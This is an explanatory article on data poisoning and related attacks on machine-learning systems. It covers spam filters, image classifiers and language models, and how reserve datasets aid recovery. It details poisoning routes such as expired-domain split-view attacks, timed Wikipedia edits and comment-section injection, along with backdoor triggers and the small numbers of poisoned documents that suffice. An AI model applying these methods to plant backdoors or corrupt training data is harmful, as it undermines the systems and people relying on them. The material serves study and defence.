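# Training, validation and test data for AI systems under attack, and reserve datasets for rebuilding models

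## What are training, validation and test data, and how can each be attacked?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker can therefore change the program by changing the examples, or learn something about how to fool it by reading them. Researchers have published attacks of this kind since 2006, first on software that detects computer worms, then on spam filters, and later on image classifiers, malware detectors and large language models. Defenders can screen data before training, look for damage in the finished model, or rebuild the model from data that the attacker never reached.

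### A spam filter, from training to test

SpamBayes, a spam filter downloaded over 700,000 times by 2008, is small enough to work through by hand. It sorts email into spam, legitimate mail ("ham") and "unsure". Nelson, Barreno and colleagues explained how it works and then broke it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008).

Training data are the examples from which a model learns its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. In SpamBayes the parameters are word scores. The program counts the spam and ham messages that contain each word *w* and computes

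P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / [ N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w) ]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word. A word scores 1 if it appears only in spam and 0 if it appears only in ham. The program then pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a word seen twice is weak evidence. When a new message arrives, the program combines the scores of its most informative words into one number between 0 and 1.

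The filter compares that number with two thresholds. By default, it labels a message ham if the number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure otherwise. The thresholds are settings that the user can change, not values learned in training. A careful user would try several pairs on messages that the filter had not trained on and keep the pair that made the fewest serious mistakes. Those messages are validation data, which are examples that a developer holds back from training to choose settings and compare candidate models.

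Test data are examples that the developer keeps out of both training and those choices, then uses to estimate how the finished model will perform. Nelson and colleagues used cross-validation, in which the sets rotate, so every message was used for testing at some point, but never in a round where the filter had trained on it.

The EU's AI Act makes the same distinctions. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, training data are used to fit the "learnable parameters", validation data to tune everything else, and testing data to provide an "independent evaluation".

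### Why the sets must not overlap

A model can do well on examples it has already seen simply by storing them. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which neural networks were trained on completely random labels. The networks reached zero error on the training data but failed on the test data. The labels contained no pattern to learn, so the networks could only have memorised them. Memorisation also inflates test scores whenever training examples leak into the test data. If a mail filter classifies about 80% of new messages correctly, but 200 of its 1,000 test messages are copies of ones it has memorised, it will score about 84%.

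Validation data become unreliable for measuring performance more slowly, through repeated use. If someone tries fifty pairs of thresholds on the same messages and keeps the best pair, its score is partly due to luck and overstates how well the filter works. This is why developers keep a separate test set.

Overlap also helps an attacker. Developers commonly split the validation set from the training set, which the AI Act allows. Poisoned data in the original collection can then end up in both sets, and tuning may favour the behaviour that the attacker planted.

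### The main attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of these attacks. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies them mainly by what they damage. An integrity violation makes the system produce outputs the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies other users timely and reliable service. A privacy compromise leaks restricted information about the data or the model. The term covers what the rest of computer security calls confidentiality.

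**Data poisoning** means adding, altering or relabelling data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The crudest aim is to make the model worse overall, which harms availability. For example, in the "dictionary attack" of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends spam containing an entire English dictionary, the victim correctly labels it as spam, and the filter trains on it.

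A hypothetical example shows why this works. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the word "escrow" appears in ten ham messages and no spam, giving it a raw score of 0. After the attacker adds 101 emails containing the word, it appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.91. The same attack raises the score of a more common word, found in 400 ham and 20 spam messages, only from 0.05 to 0.23. Ordinary mail contains many rare words, so the attack can make it look like spam. In the real experiment, adding 101 attack emails to 10,000 messages cut accuracy so far that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter on.

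Targeted poisoning aims at a few chosen inputs and harms integrity. In the "focused attack" from the same experiments, the attacker tries to keep one particular email, such as a competitor's bid, from reaching its recipient by sending spam that contains words likely to appear in that email. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target emails.

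Older papers define "integrity" and "availability" attacks differently from NIST. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses "integrity" for attacks that let hostile input through and "availability" for attacks that block legitimate input, so making a filter hide a single bid counts as an attack on availability. Under NIST's scheme it is an integrity violation, because the filter still works for everyone else.

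A **backdoor** is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern (the trigger). In BadNets, the first published backdoor attack (2017), researchers pasted a small patch onto some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. This too harms integrity, and it is measured by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Both can be high at once. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) points out that natural data almost never contain the trigger, so the backdoor leaves ordinary performance unchanged.

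In **clean-label poisoning**, every altered example still has a label that looks correct. The term describes a constraint on the attacker, who may target either availability or integrity. It applies to attacks on any system in which outsiders supply the examples and someone else labels them. It also applies to the dictionary attack, because those emails really were spam.

Standard performance figures usually show general degradation but may not show subtler poisoning. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested a clean-label attack on image classifiers, training 72 models at each of three poisoning levels. Validation accuracy settled at about 80% at every level, and the curves were indistinguishable, even though the poisoning level clearly affected the attack.

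An **evasion attack** changes an input to a finished model to make the model get it wrong. It harms integrity without changing the training data. Spammers do this when they disguise their wording. Real attacks tend to be unsophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

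Theft harms confidentiality. An attacker may break in and copy the files, or may extract information from the model's answers. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training set, data reconstruction recovers the content of records, and model extraction recovers details of the model itself. According to the NIST taxonomy, an attacker cannot extract an exact copy of a model through queries, but can sometimes build a different model that performs about as well.

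That taxonomy has no separate entry for destroying data, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to conventional cybersecurity. Destroying data harms availability by the usual definitions, but the harm is delayed. If someone deletes a spam filter's training messages, the filter keeps working, and the owner is affected only when it needs retraining.

### What an attacker gains from each set

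NIST uses "testing data control" to mean control over the inputs that reach a model in use, as in evasion. But in the table below, "test data" means the examples that the developer held back.

| | Altering it | Reading it | Deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | A model that fails generally (availability), or fails on chosen inputs or triggers (integrity) | Private records, and material for building a substitute model or designing poison (confidentiality) | The owner cannot retrain, or trace a fault to its source (availability) |
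| **Validation data** | The developer picks bad settings or prefers a poisoned candidate (integrity) | Poison designed against the score that the developer watches (confidentiality) | The developer has to tune blind, or on the training data (availability) |
| **Test data** | A bad model passes, or a good one fails (integrity) | A model prepared for the test, or an attack on whatever the test leaves out (confidentiality) | No independent evidence that the model, or its replacement, works (availability) |

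Altering training data has by far the largest experimental literature. Much of the rest of the table is inference from the job that each set does. Reading validation data is a partial exception, because some attack designs take that access for granted. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), the attacker solves one optimisation problem nested inside another:

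choose poison D_p to maximise Loss(validation data; w*), where w* minimises Loss(training data + D_p; w)

The inner problem is the victim's training run, which produces the parameters w* from the poisoned data. The outer problem is to adjust the poison so that those parameters perform as badly as possible on the defender's validation set. More validation data can make this attack more damaging. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) found that test error rose with larger validation sets on two standard image collections, because the poison no longer overfitted to a few validation examples. That held for models trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters small. With regularisation, the best size for the validation set depended on the task.

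### Describing the attacker

A claim that a model withstands poisoning means little until someone says what the attacker wants, knows and controls.

The attacker's goal includes which property to attack and how broad the damage should be, whether it affects one email, every input with a trigger, or the whole service.

The literature distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see answers. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between and may, for instance, know the design but not the parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it to assess the worst case.

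The spam experiments show that attackers do more damage when they know which words the victim's legitimate email is likely to contain. Nelson and colleagues model this knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate email. In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack email does not change the scores of other words, and raising one word's score never lowers a message's total, so extra words never hurt the attacker. The best attack for someone with no knowledge therefore includes every word in the language, though an attacker who knows the target email needs only the words in it. Partial knowledge also helped. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than a dictionary of 98,568 words, because people use slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out.

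An attacker's control over training data varies in kind and amount. The attackers in these experiments could write the body of an email but not its headers, and the victim always labelled their mail as spam. The poisoning rate, *k*/*n*, measures the amount of control, where *k* of the *n* training examples are poisoned. For the dictionary attack, *k* = 101 and *n* = 10,101, so the rate is 1%.

That ratio can make an attack look smaller than it was. A set of 204 attack emails gave a poisoning rate of 2%, but contained between six and seven times as many words as the whole original dataset. Published rates also need checking. Nelson and colleagues describe one focused attack as 300 emails, or 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of the 5,000 messages they started from.

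### The dataset or the fielded model

A fielded model is one in use outside the laboratory, where adversaries may query, observe or capture it. An attack on the model differs from an attack on the dataset, even if users see similar symptoms. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) is organized around this distinction and sorts attacks by direction, such as from data to model (poisoning) or from model to data (membership inference). It also shows that one kind of attack can make another more effective. Poisoning can make a model leak more about who was in its training set, and a stolen model can help an attacker recover training data.

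If the dataset is poisoned, a new model trained on the same files is likely to have the same fault, so the owner has to find the bad examples or go back to data that the attacker did not touch. If the attacker has only studied or captured the fielded model, the data are still sound and retraining will produce a working model, but the attacker's knowledge may still apply to it. Inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies that trace this to similar decision boundaries, the lines along which a model divides one class from another. The owner therefore needs a replacement that differs from the old model in ways that matter to the attacker, and clean data alone do not guarantee that.

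A reserve dataset is data that an owner stores separately from the working data to rebuild a model if someone compromises the working data or the deployed model. A clean copy of the old training set may be enough to recover from poisoning, but replacing a captured model may require examples that it was not trained on.

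## How does an attacker get bad data into a training set?

In the SpamBayes experiments, the filter trained on incoming mail, so the attacker only had to send email. Attackers can't simply send data to most training sets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that researchers had written hundreds of papers on the damage an attacker could do, assuming the attacker could already change the data. Carlini and colleagues studied whether an outsider could get bad data in at all.

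An attacker can falsify data when it is created, collected, labeled or stored, or can use the finished model and submit bad data that is later added to the training set. The stage of the attack determines which copies are affected. A falsified recording is false in every copy, including any reserve, while tampering at a later stage leaves earlier copies clean.

### Changing the object that someone records

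*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) gives the example of a military that collects radar signatures, the patterns of echoes that aircraft return, to train a system that recognises an enemy's aircraft. Because the enemy owns the aircraft, it can alter them to change their signatures without hacking a computer. In peacetime, it might fly them with reflectors that enlarge the echo, then remove the reflectors when a war starts.

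Checks for tampering would find nothing, because the sensor worked, the storage was secure, and the label names the right aircraft. Comiter adds that an enemy may disguise its aircraft just because someone might be collecting data, without knowing that anyone is. An enemy that does know can interfere more deliberately. His precedent comes from a 2004 newspaper report, which said the United States learned that Russia was stealing pipeline software and planted a flaw that caused an explosion. That case involved software, so it is stronger evidence that an enemy would want to interfere than that it could do so by corrupting training data.

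Comiter argues this but reports no experiment. For the attack to work, the enemy also has to keep up the disguise whenever someone might be recording. If it does, a backup of the recordings won't help. The collector would need recordings from before the disguise began, or from a kind of sensor that the disguise doesn't affect.

### Posting on public web pages

Large language models learn mostly from web text, and much of that comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. An attacker can put up a website, but the crawler may never visit it and the developer's filters may discard it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a shortcut: the comment sections of pages that other people own. They estimated the chance that a malicious comment reaches a finished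 training set as

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first term, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved pages with their own text and ran a standard extraction tool, which kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. They then applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%.

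The filters did little to separate poisoned pages from clean ones. Pages with their original comments survived at a rate of 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference from the poisoned pages significant. Most pages failed for ordinary reasons such as language or quality.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would have to post on every page with comments in the crawl to reach it. Earlier experiments had found that 250 poisoned pages were enough to plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get that many. That estimate includes attempts on the 97% of pages that have no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would have roughly a 4% chance of success per page and would need to post about 6,300 comments, provided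 that every site accepted them. Many sites would reject them, and the scan could not detect spam protection running on a site's server.

Graf and colleagues posted comments only to WordPress sites that they ran themselves, so no live website received a poisoned comment. The sites used default settings, which allowed anonymous comments. They also trained small models, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, on text that contained comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.001% of the training text, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5% to 63.7%. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, removed most of the effect. After it, the poisoned model's preference was 53.6%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model.

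Advertisements also put a stranger's text on other people's pages, but they failed as a way to get text into the training set because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which also makes poisoning harder. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the more artificial kinds of poison, such as strings meant to make a model produce nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of the slanted claims.

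After the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users of the art site ArtStation uploaded images reading "NoAI" to taint the training data of future generators. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats the protest as proof that targeted poisoning is no longer academic conjecture. The protest proves intent, but it doesn't show that any dataset included the images or that any model changed.

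### Buying the domains behind a list of links

Many image datasets are too large or legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. The list stays fixed after publication, but whoever controls a web address can change the image behind it.

**Split-view poisoning** exploits the difference between the image the maintainer saw when compiling the list of links and the one a later user downloads. The simplest way to do this is to buy an expired domain name. The attacker then controls every image that the list points to on that domain. The attacker can't change the captions, so they look for domains whose images already have useful ones.

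Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could buy. They looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. For $1,000, they report minimum shares of 0.01% to 0.61% in their table, depending on the dataset, but 0.02% to 0.79% in their text.

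Older lists were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were also vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues checked the image list COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would buy enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. The list had taken nearly a year to compile, and some of its domains had expired in that time.

This kind of attack works only on people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged requests for a year, answering each image request with a "not found" error. They received about 15 million requests a month, some from web crawlers and other visitors that were not downloading the datasets. To exclude these, they counted an internet address only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on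 their domains, contacted all six domains, and sent at least half of its requests for images in that dataset. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers did not poison any real downloader's data. To test the effect on a model, they replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 replacements for each target, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to six of ten target images. This showed that the access to real downloaders they gained in the live part of the study would have been enough to cause harm.

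Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, by searching for domains that had changed both owner and images since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions, a list of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image. Anyone who downloaded the dataset would have collected those adverts under the old captions, though apparently nobody intended this. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed by April 2022. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. The search could still have missed a careful attacker with a small number of images.

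#### What dataset curators have changed

The prices above are out of date, and part of the weakness has since been fixed. By the time the study appeared at a security conference in 2024, six of the datasets had begun publishing a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

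The hash check is optional because some users would rather have more images than a strict check allows. Websites resize and recompress images all the time, and a strict check discards those images along with any poisoned ones. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original files. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the study had no hashes.

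Official advice has changed little since. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, still calls split-view poisoning a viable threat and recommends that curators publish hashes. Its cost figures come from the 2023 study, so they don't show what an attack would cost today.

A user who kept a copy downloaded before the domains changed hands would have the original images, so an old copy can be safer than a new one against this kind of attack.

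### Editing a crowd-written site before a snapshot

Model developers mostly train on snapshots of Wikipedia, which are dated copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes for download. In **frontrunning poisoning**, an attacker makes a bad edit to an article just before the snapshot reaches it. Other editors usually undo bad edits quickly, but even if they revert this one minutes later, it stays in the snapshot permanently.

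The attacker needs to know when the copying will happen. At the time of the 2023 study, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, at a similar speed each time. Using earlier snapshots, Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about half an hour, when most articles would be copied. They then examined 18 months of public edit records to see how long bad edits survived, and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

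An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot, or so early that someone reverts it first. Carlini and colleagues combined the two risks:

share that lands = average over articles of P(not yet reverted) × [1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0]

The 6.5% figure uses the pessimistic end of each timing estimate. It is closer to the chance that a single well-timed edit succeeds than to a forecast of the damage, although NSA repeats it as the share of Wikipedia that attackers could poison. To poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia, someone would have to edit every article in it, and Wikipedia would block the account long before that. But an attacker who cared about only one article could try again at the next snapshot.

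Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 other languages they tested were easier to poison than English, partly because smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the process easier to predict. The median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. The researchers calculated these figures from real records and made no edits themselves.

They proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding the snapshot back while trusted editors review recent changes. They estimated that editors would catch 50% of bad edits if the wait was five minutes and 90% if it was a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before publication. It is unclear whether Wikipedia then changed its procedure. In May 2025 the NSA still recommended both remedies and described the snapshots as predictable.

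After a frontrunning attack, the live page is corrected within hours, but the stored copy still contains the poisoned data. A reserve dataset that includes this old snapshot therefore preserves the poison.

#### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a Russian-linked influence operation that has placed manipulated content on the open web and in several language editions of Wikipedia. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) lists it among four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning and dates its activity from 2014 to 2025. He writes that the content "may later be scraped" into training data or turn up through retrieval. The claim about training data is a prediction, and confirming it would require inspecting a training set or comparing models trained with and without the material.

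Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so one that repeats a false Pravda story was not necessarily trained on it. If the story came from a search, blocking the page would fix the problem, but retraining the model would not.

Two of Hershkovitz's other cases are research studies. One, which he describes as "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION" in 2023, is the study by Carlini and colleagues, who altered neither. The other is a 2018 study on models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The fourth case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, belongs under user feedback.

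### Labelling contractors

Developers often hire outside workers to label raw data. A dishonest worker can corrupt the data by mislabelling it, without creating or altering any content. Comiter uses the toy example of a face-recognition door that should admit Alice but not Bob. If some of the pictures labelled "Alice" show Bob, the system learns to let Bob in. For language models, labelling often means ranking answers, and a worker could consistently favour those that contain a particular claim.

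Experiments have shown many times that false labels damage a model, and BadNets relied on such labels. But the researchers in those experiments controlled the dataset and could change anything in it. A contractor sees only part of the data, and the employer may give the same item to several people and compare their answers. The experiments therefore show what false labels do once they are in the training set, but not how many a real contractor could get past such checks.

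Hershkovitz lists insiders and annotation work among the plausible ways to get bad data into a training set. The NSA advises that each person who revises a dataset should digitally sign the revision, and gives the same advice for human feedback on model answers. A signature helps trace a bad label to its author once someone notices it, but doesn't stop a dishonest worker from signing a false label.

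### User feedback

Some systems, such as the spam filter in the first section, keep learning from the people who use them. The experiments by Nelson and colleagues show how an outsider can exploit this. NSA therefore tells organisations to protect user feedback to the same standard as training data, and to retest the model each time they add new feedback.

The best-known real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. That work and Hershkovitz's primer both class the episode as data poisoning. However, the public evidence consists of the tweets, and a chatbot can post offensive tweets because it has updated its parameters, because it keeps recent conversations in memory, or because a user has told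 it what to say. The case is good evidence that real attackers will abuse a system that responds to them and that Tay's outputs changed, but it doesn't show that the attackers altered a stored training set.

Federated learning gives users even more control. Each user's device trains a small model on local data and sends the result to the developer, who combines the results into one model. The data never leave the device, which protects privacy but also prevents the developer from inspecting them. As Comiter notes, an attacker can manipulate both the data and the training program on their own device. By 2019, researchers had demonstrated one such attack that planted a backdoor and another that made the shared model worse in general.

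### Breaking into storage

Comiter points out that even if a dataset is private and carefully verified, an intruder who reaches its files could add poisoned examples or corrupt good ones. The intruder could also leave the data alone and replace the finished model with a poisoned one. NSA adds the threat of insiders, who don't need to break in, and asks organisations to guard against both intruders and insiders from the moment the data arrive.

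Write access to the stored training files gives an attacker more freedom than any other route, because the attacker can change examples and labels together and pick exactly which ones. Someone who buys an expired domain cannot change the captions, and someone who posts comments cannot choose which pages the developer will keep. However, getting write access requires an ordinary computer intrusion, with the usual risk of getting caught.

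Neither source describes an intruder altering training data, but it is reasonable to infer the danger from the many break-ins in which intruders altered other kinds of files. A separate reserve has its clearest value against this kind of attack, because a copy that was made before the intrusion, and that the intruder could not write to, is unaffected.

### How well attested each route is

Real attackers have targeted public pages, crowd-edited sites and systems that respond to their users. None of the accounts above shows that they altered a training set. This may be partly because commercial developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can see a model's output but not the data behind it.

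| Route | Strongest demonstration | Use by a real attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded object** | None; Comiter argues from who controls the object | No case in these sources |
| **Public web pages** | Laboratory: Graf and colleagues simulated the crawl and posted only to their own test sites | ArtStation protest; no effect on a dataset shown |
| **Link lists** | Live infrastructure for access: Carlini and colleagues owned the domains and logged real downloads. Laboratory for the poisoning itself | The researchers searched two datasets and found none |
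| **Crowd-edited sites** | Calculation from live edit records; no test edits | Pravda network; pages altered, training data not shown to be |
| **Labelling contractors** | Laboratory: false labels work, but the experiments did not test contractors | No case in these sources |
| **User feedback** | Laboratory: spam filters and federated learning | Tay; outputs altered, training data not shown to be |
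| **Storage** | None specific to training data; inferred from ordinary intrusions | No case in these sources |

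## How much poisoned data does an attack need?

Someone who buys lapsed domains or posts comments can get only a limited number of poisoned examples into a training set. Whether that is enough depends on the attack. For simple backdoors in language models, the number an attacker needs barely changes as the dataset grows. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything probably needs more poisoned examples for a larger dataset.

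### Two optimisation problems, one inside the other

The nested problem in the first section had an attacker who wanted to raise the victim's validation loss. In the general form, the attacker can have any goal, G:

choose D_p, a set of *k* examples, to maximise G(w*)

where w* minimises (1 − *k*/*n*) · L_clean(w) + (*k*/*n*) · L_poison(w)

As before, *k* of the *n* training examples come from the attacker. The model's parameters are w, and their values after training are w*. L_clean(w) and L_poison(w) are the model's average loss, or error, on the clean and the poisoned examples. The victim can't tell which examples are poisoned, so training minimises the combined loss. G measures how well the trained model meets the attacker's goal, using the attack success rate for a backdoor and the loss on ordinary inputs for an attack on general performance.

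Testing one candidate for D_p requires training a whole model, so an exact solution is infeasible for large models. Most of the experiments below use a fixed recipe for the poison, change *k* or *n*, and measure G.

The SpamBayes formula from the first section gives one case where only the poisoning rate matters, as the poisoned loss's weight of *k*/*n* suggests, and one where that isn't true. In that section's example, 101 attack emails raised the score of "escrow" to 0.91 in a training set of 10,000 messages, ten of which were legitimate emails containing the word. If the clean mail doubles, 20 legitimate emails contain "escrow", and the same 101 attack emails raise its score only to 0.83. The attacker has to send 202 to get back to 0.91.

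If the attacker uses a nonsense word that no legitimate email contains, the word's raw score is 1 however much clean mail there is. The program's adjustment for rare words depends on how many messages contain the word, not on the size of the training set. The attacker therefore needs the same number of emails for a training set of any size.

A backdoor trigger is like the nonsense word. Clean data almost never contain it, so training on clean examples doesn't counteract the planted behaviour, and a large model can lower its loss on clean and poisoned data at once. Language models don't score words this way, so the comparison only suggests what to expect.

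### The 250-document result

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

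The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test the models, Souly and colleagues had them continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

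With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model.

Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have partly made up for the dilution of the poisoned data. Size does not seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models gave similar results when trained on half, standard and double amounts of data.

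Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and hardly on the poisoning rate. The model needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for one parameter update. The researchers hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, a larger dataset puts more clean updates between the poisoned ones but doesn't change the number of poisoned updates.

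#### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

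The researchers then fitted a curve to the Llama results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β)

On this curve, an attacker needs only three or four more examples when *n* increases a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the curve summarizes the range they tested and is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

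The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends partly on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

#### What the study left open

The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. The researchers planted only simple behaviours, and they did not test whether the poison would survive the full training that turns a language model into a commercial assistant. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". A more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents, or a number that grows with the dataset.

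### Extensions in 2026

The clearest later test concerns AI agents, models that can run commands and use other software. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to take an unwanted action when it met a trigger, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. Again, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. No attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000.

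The clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoored models took the unwanted action on more than 2% of requests without the trigger. An attacker who controls most of a dataset may therefore produce a model that misbehaves often enough without the trigger to be noticed.

Other attacks need far fewer examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks on low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model. The backdoor worked reliably with 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and with 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, the 23 examples made up 4.2% of the training set, so reporting only the percentage would make this attack look much larger than the 250-document one.

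"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned examples a given attack needs stays about the same as the dataset grows. Other attacks may need more or fewer than 250. The 2026 work extends the finding to a new behaviour in fine-tuning, but the 72 models are still the main evidence for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training.

### Image classifiers at 5%, 10% and 20%

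Research on image classifiers usually reports poisoning rates. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 small greyscale images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Their backdoor used the BadNets method, with a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger.

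Each pair of figures below gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second, in per cent.

| Images and classifier | Accuracy without poison | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST**, logistic regression | 90.1 | 90.1 / 98.6 | 89.8 / 98.9 | 89.8 / 98.8 |
| **MNIST**, linear support vector machine | 84.0 | 83.3 / 99.6 | 84.2 / 99.6 | 82.9 / 99.6 |
| **MNIST**, random forest | 94.8 | 94.8 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 | 94.3 / 100 |
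| **Fashion-MNIST**, logistic regression | 83.0 | 82.3 / 96.7 | 82.5 / 98.8 | 82.0 / 98.7 |
| **Fashion-MNIST**, linear support vector machine | 76.7 | 76.2 / 99.3 | 76.4 / 99.5 | 73.4 / 99.4 |
| **Fashion-MNIST**, random forest | 84.6 | 84.6 / 99.2 | 83.9 / 100 | 84.5 / 100 |

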